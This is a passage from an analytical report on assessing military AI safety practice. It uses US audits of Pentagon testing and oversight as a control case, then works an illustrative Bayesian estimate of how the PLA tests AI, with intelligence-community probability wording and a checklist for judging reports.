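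The independent test office is in worse shape. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the staff cuts Hegseth ordered in 2025 left the remaining staff with more programs, some in fields they did not know. Those staff warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Scanlon's *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track purchasing route, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand that work. These programs cover all kinds of weapons, not just AI.

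The next table gives rough marks for the six parts of safety practice before and after the audits.

| Part | First mark | What the audits and officials added | Second mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Good | Independent testers oversee about one fast-track program in seven | Mixed |
| Limits on use | Good | Four of ten systems had no matching requirement | Mixed |
| Human control | Fair | Almost nothing | Fair |
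| Containment and security | Fair | Almost nothing | Fair |
| Incident handling | Unknown | Three of ten respondents unsure about monitoring | Weak |
| Staff with authority to object | Good | Idle council, empty posts, smaller test office | Weak |

The procedure would therefore have rated the United States as more careful than it was. Its worst mistake would have been in judging whether staff had authority to object. The council existed on paper whether or not it met, so an outsider could not tell from its existence whether it was meeting. An analyst who finds a PLA committee on AI safety should expect the same problem, and look for dated minutes, decisions or delayed projects before treating the committee as evidence of careful practice.

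The audits also provide a real number for one step in the invented chain from worry to safe outcome. By the Pentagon's own records, 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still unfinished in April 2026. It had therefore carried out about 55% of its written commitments after nearly four years, in a country with active auditors. Replacing one of the chain's four 80% steps with 55% cuts the chance of a safe outcome from 41% to 28%.

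GAO did not choose the ten systems to represent the 378 the department reported. Even in a random sample, four failures out of ten would fit a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Test office staff have a reason to sound alarmed, since many of their colleagues lost their jobs. The survey's respondents had a reason to play down problems because they were describing systems in their own organisations, so their admissions deserve more weight. Auditors also look for problems, but the same survey found that nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to, which is probably more than an outsider who had read only Hegseth's memorandum would have expected.

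The American record is also becoming less useful as a control. Terrill (2026) writes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the test office removed all its public reports from its website. If a PLA test institute did this, many analysts would suspect that it had something to hide. In the American case, the removal followed a loss of testing capacity, as GAO's report shows. This one case supports the suspicious reading, but it can't show how often that reading would be right.

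### Are American thresholds falling because of the race?

If the control case is changing, analysts need to know in which direction. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race with China is lowering the safety standard that Americans accept for military AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry.

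Khlaaf and Myers West begin their argument with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of technological risk. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone has to act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people and a design target of one per 100 million. He thought elected institutions should decide how much risk to accept and engineers should only measure it. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that he did this work during a real arms race. They argue that no public body has set such a threshold for AI, so companies with an interest in selling the technology have done so instead. They add that hasty adoption could weaken the United States against China, since unreliable AI gives an enemy more to exploit.

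Events since then fit parts of the argument. In his memorandum, Hegseth calls the change to AI "a race", creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law, and makes the 30-day deadline for new models a main criterion in purchasing. Courtney, a US Navy officer, notes that the armed services routinely need three to six months or longer just to approve software for their networks.

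Supporters of the changes see delay as a danger in itself, because soldiers may die for lack of a better weapon. Hegseth's order on the test office, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, describes some of its work as redundant and a drag on getting the best systems to troops. Courtney sees the defence act as a counterweight to the memorandum, and the new board can't waive what Congress has written into law. The Pentagon also accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had not carried them out by October 2026.

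There is strong evidence that the Pentagon has reduced its checks and that competition is one of its stated reasons. It is harder to establish that the Pentagon now accepts more risk, because no public document gives an acceptable failure rate for American military AI, either before 2025 or now. But the difference between reducing checks and accepting more risk may matter little in practice, because nobody can tell whether a weapon exceeds an acceptable failure rate if its shortcomings aren't recorded.

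Khlaaf and Myers West also borrow Starr's claim that autocracies weigh risk by the harm to the regime and give less weight to the individual. Analysts should handle this claim with care, because Starr said the same of military organisations, which would include the Pentagon. Taken alone, the claim about autocracies would support the idea that China must be careless because it is America's opposite.

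### How Chinese analysts read American military AI

Chinese specialists study the United States as closely as Americans study China. Some of the 59 articles Bresnick analysed describe how foreign militaries, mostly the US military, have developed particular AI systems. Many authors fear the PLA is still behind. Others are more hopeful. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. These authors mainly measure the PLA's capability against that of the United States. An author who believes the Americans are ahead may want the PLA to copy their test methods or to move faster.

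Other Chinese writers, such as those at the Fudan University centre and the Global Times, focus more on American haste. The Fudan centre was right that the Pentagon emphasises speed, since Hegseth's memorandum openly puts it first. But the number of people using GenAI.mil can't show how well anyone tested it, and American analysts should be just as cautious about PLA boasts of how many units use a new system.

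These readings are open to the same biases. State media gain from an alarming account of the United States, and engineers who write that the PLA is behind may be hoping for funding. A Chinese analyst who reads GAO's reports could easily mistake a difference in how many failures the two countries publish for a difference in how careful they are. If planners in Beijing concluded that Washington had accepted more risk to win a race, they might decide they had to do the same, which would give Americans better grounds for the "but-China" argument.

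Analysts can test a method by swapping roles. Heuer recommends having people act out the other side, because only imagining it seldom changes their thinking. One colleague could play a researcher in Beijing, using only American documents and the team's rules for reading Chinese ones. If those rules produce a judgement about the Pentagon that the team knows is wrong, the team should change them before applying them to the PLA.

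## Combining the evidence into one estimate

An analyst who has corrected the rules on a known program can try them on the PLA. The worked example here is about how the PLA tests AI before use. It covers the PLA as a whole because the public evidence is seldom about a single command. The studies in the example are real, but all the probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often a careful or a careless army would produce such evidence.

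The analyst considers three explanations:

- A, routine independent testing: people outside the development team test each system in realistic conditions before a unit receives it.
- B, uneven testing: some systems or commands get thorough tests and others get few.
- C, mostly nominal testing: the contractor gives a demonstration and an officer signs a form.

With no base rate, the analyst starts by giving A, B and C a probability of one third each, then estimates how probable each piece of evidence would be if A, B or C were true.

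| Evidence | A: routine | B: uneven | C: nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts complain in journals about poor testing | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Purchase requests set accuracy limits but short schedules | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The official newspaper insists on human authority | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product of the column | 0.108 | 0.378 | 0.216 |
| Result | 15% | 54% | 31% |

Each result is the column's product divided by the sum of all three products, 0.702. The equal starting beliefs cancel out.

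The complaints come from the journal articles that Bresnick studied. A gets 0.3 because some engineers would ask for better tests even in an army that tested well. B gets the highest figure because specialists who have seen good testing in one project will notice when another lacks it. Under C there would be more to complain about, but fewer testers to complain. Someone could reasonably give C 0.7 as well, because Bresnick found that the articles discuss how to set up testing in more detail than what is wrong with existing tests, which would also fit an army with few tests to criticise. Giving C 0.7 would raise its probability only from 31% to 34%.

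The purchase requests are weaker evidence. A careful army would probably set accuracy limits and allow more time for trials, while a careless one would omit the limits and set short deadlines. The requests show a mixture of these features, which fits B best, but only by 0.6 to 0.4. Probasco and colleagues had no information on how the systems performed in tests, so a higher ratio would be hard to defend.

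The newspaper's promise is equally likely under all three explanations, so it doesn't change the estimate, however often it is printed. Other PLA Daily articles are more useful. Lim found some that warn of a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a model trained on narrow data does well in evaluation and badly elsewhere. These warnings are complaints about testing, so they belong with the journal complaints in the first row.

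### When two pieces of evidence are partly one

Multiplying the rows is valid only if, under each explanation, seeing one piece of evidence does not change the chance of seeing the next. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick draws on his time as a CIA analyst to describe how this condition can fail. If a large country moves troops towards a small neighbour's border, that alone looks like strong evidence of a coming invasion. But the movements hardly change the odds if, after weeks of threats and military alerts, the only believable alternative is a campaign of heavy pressure that stops short of invasion, since such a campaign would include troop movements too.

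The PLA example has a similar weakness. Bresnick wrote the study of the complaints and co-wrote the study of the requests, so one researcher's sense of what is worth reporting influenced both. The complaints may also have influenced the requests themselves, since a buyer who has read them may add an accuracy limit in response. If the requests would then be equally likely under A, B and C, they add no evidence, and the complaints alone give 19% for A, 44% for B and 38% for C. B's lead over C shrinks from 23 points to 6.

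The requests are probably only partly independent of the other evidence. One rough correction is to halve their weight by taking the square root of each figure in their row, which gives 17%, 49% and 34%.

The complaints are also not independent of one another. The National University of Defense Technology appears 14 times among the author affiliations in Bresnick's 59 articles, more than twice as often as any other institution. An analyst who treated each article as separate evidence would count the prevailing views at one university many times.

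Zlotnick also points out that evidence about a government's current policy loses value with time, since governments change their minds. The complaints date from 2020 to 2022 and the requests from 2023 and 2024, so the estimate describes the PLA of those years better than the PLA of late 2026. Giving both items half weight for their age would move the result to 23%, 44% and 33%, close to the analyst's starting estimate.

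Some evidence also changes the thing it is evidence about. The Central Military Commission's rules against "fabricated training results" are more likely to appear in an army where officers fake results, but they may also make officers more honest. Zlotnick's example is President Kennedy's 1962 warnings against Soviet missiles in Cuba. An analyst reading them mechanically would count them as a sign that missiles were coming, though Kennedy meant to deter the Soviet Union from sending them. For such cases, Zlotnick suggests that the analyst imagine even odds before seeing the evidence and judge directly what the odds should be after seeing it.

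### How the starting belief changes the answer

The next table repeats the calculation with different starting beliefs. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Starting belief (A, B, C) | Evidence counted | A: routine | B: uneven | C: nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | Complaints and requests | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| One third each | Complaints only | 19% | 44% | 38% |
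| Suspicious: 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | Complaints and requests | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| Trusting: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Complaints and requests | 32% | 57% | 11% |
| Even odds on A: 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Complaints and requests | 27% | 47% | 27% |

A suspicious analyst and a trusting one who agree about every piece of evidence still disagree about the PLA. Two weak items of evidence together double the odds that its testing is nominal rather than routine. This moves the suspicious analyst from 6:1 to 12:1 and the trusting one from 1:6 to 1:3, which is too small a change to settle their disagreement.

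Starting at one third each isn't neutral, because it assumes, before the analyst has read anything, a one-in-three chance that the PLA tests routinely. An analyst who starts with even odds of routine testing ends with a 73% chance that the PLA falls short of it, compared with 85% in the first row.

B's probability is also higher because B is vague. Any large army will test some systems better than others, and the American audits suggest that the Pentagon does. Zlotnick recommends splitting such catch-all explanations. In one version of B, the PLA tests weapons thoroughly and office software lightly. In another, it does the reverse, which would be far more dangerous. The evidence doesn't favor either version, so each would get about 27%, and nominal testing, at 31%, would become the most likely explanation. A reader should therefore be wary of any report that names a "most likely explanation"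 without saying how the author divided up the alternatives.

Several people should make the estimate separately, as with Heuer's matrix. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how a CIA office did this in the mid-1970s for the risk of war in the Middle East. Each analyst submitted evidence, a coordinator merged the lists, and everyone then rated every item alone. The published reports listed the evidence and charted the range of the analysts' estimates around the middle one. The office kept individual estimates on the main questions anonymous because it had noticed that analysts tended slightly to manipulate the results when they disliked the trend. Schweitzer also warns that people keep reading more precision into a number than is justified.

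### Words of probability

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, set a common standard for putting such results into words in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must express likelihood using a term from one of two sets of seven. The table shows the first set and where the PLA example falls.

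| Term | Probability | Explanation in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | A, routine testing (15%) |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | C, nominal testing (31%) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | B, uneven testing (54%) |
| Likely | 55–80% | |
| Very likely | 80–95% | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | |

The ranges matter because people understand the same words differently. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that readers' interpretations vary with context, including how severe the outcome would be. Someone may take "unlikely" to mean a higher chance when the subject is a nuclear accident than when it is rain. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read an imaginary intelligence assessment. Their interpretations were significantly closer to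 NATO's standard when the text gave numerical ranges, with or without the words, than when it gave words alone.

Even when each probability word has a defined range, a small change in the estimate can change the word. Uneven testing is a "roughly even chance" at 54%, but it becomes "likely" at 57% for the trusting analyst and "unlikely" at 44% if only the complaints count. Printing the number beside the word is safer, and few public reports on the PLA do so. Probasco and colleagues write that many of the purchase requests are "likely" trials or prototypes, and a reader can't tell whether that means 60% or 90%.

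### Words of confidence

Confidence is separate from likelihood. A weather forecaster with excellent data and someone who is guessing may both give a 50% chance of rain. ODNI lets analysts base their confidence on their reasoning, the quantity and quality of their sources, and their understanding of the topic. It doesn't let them state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

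The directive does not define the levels. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces official wording that ties high confidence to good information from multiple sources, and adds that such a judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not good enough or well corroborated enough for a higher level. A 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University reports that agencies still disagreed about the criteria and that most intelligence products seemed to default to "moderate".

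The same paper points out that some combinations of likelihood and confidence make no sense. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that one country will "probably" invade another, but not with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade, because near-certainty needs strong evidence.

For the PLA example, low confidence is the right level. The two useful items share a researcher, both are ageing, outsiders can't check the purchase requests, and neither study includes the results of a PLA test. If the illustrative figures were real estimates, the finding would read:

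There is a roughly even chance (54%) that the PLA tests its AI unevenly before use. It is unlikely (31%) that most of its testing is nominal, and very unlikely (15%) that independent testing is routine. Other reasonable starting beliefs would give 45–57%, 11–51% and 4–32% respectively. Confidence in these estimates is low. They rest on journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and purchase requests from 2023 and 2024, and one researcher worked on the studies of both. They also assume that specialists complain more when testing is poor. Repeated purchase requests that name an independent tester would make nominal testing much less likely.

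The finding gives a range for each figure because "very unlikely" is an awkward match for low confidence. The 15% alone would make the estimate seem more certain than the evidence allows.

The last sentence follows ODNI's advice to name signs that would change the judgement. If an analyst found such a series of requests, and the chance of finding one were 0.5 under A, 0.25 under B and 0.05 under C, the estimate would move to 34% for A, 59% for B and 7% for C. That one good item would count more against nominal testing than everything else in the example. Wang and colleagues' review of PLA writings (RAND, 2026) suggests also watching exercises, newly fielded unmanned systems, and temporary transfers of PLA personnel to civilian AI projects. These would reveal more about how the PLA gathers data and trains its people than about whether it tests.

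### A checklist for reading someone else's report

Most readers will never make such an estimate, but they can ask how an author reached one. Some of these questions are adapted from ODNI's standards, and others come from the mistakes in the Soviet and American cases. A report that fails several of them can still be right, but readers have less reason to believe it. The second, third and fourth questions matter most, because careful wording can't make up for failing them.

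| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which program, and which part of its safety practice, is the author judging? | The subject is "China" or "the Pentagon" as a whole |
| Which other explanations did the author consider? | Only "careful" and "careless" |
| Would the evidence look different if the conclusion were false? | Official promises or denials count as findings |
| How many original sources are there? | Several articles go back to one study, one leak or one defector |
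| What could each source know, and what did it stand to gain? | A contractor's brochure serves as proof that a system works |
| Can a reader check the evidence? | No original text, link or saved copy |
| Does the author separate what a document says from what it might mean? | A disputed translation appears as a plain quotation |
| How old is the evidence? | Present-tense claims rest on documents from several years ago |
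| What did the author believe at the start? | Every earlier report by the same author reached the same verdict |
| Do words such as "likely" come with numbers? | "May" and "could" carry the main conclusion |
| Does the author explain the level of confidence? | "Moderate confidence" without a reason |
| What would change the author's mind? | Finding nothing counts as proof of concealment |
| Would the author accept the same reasoning about their own country? | The author compares one side's rules with the other side's scandals |
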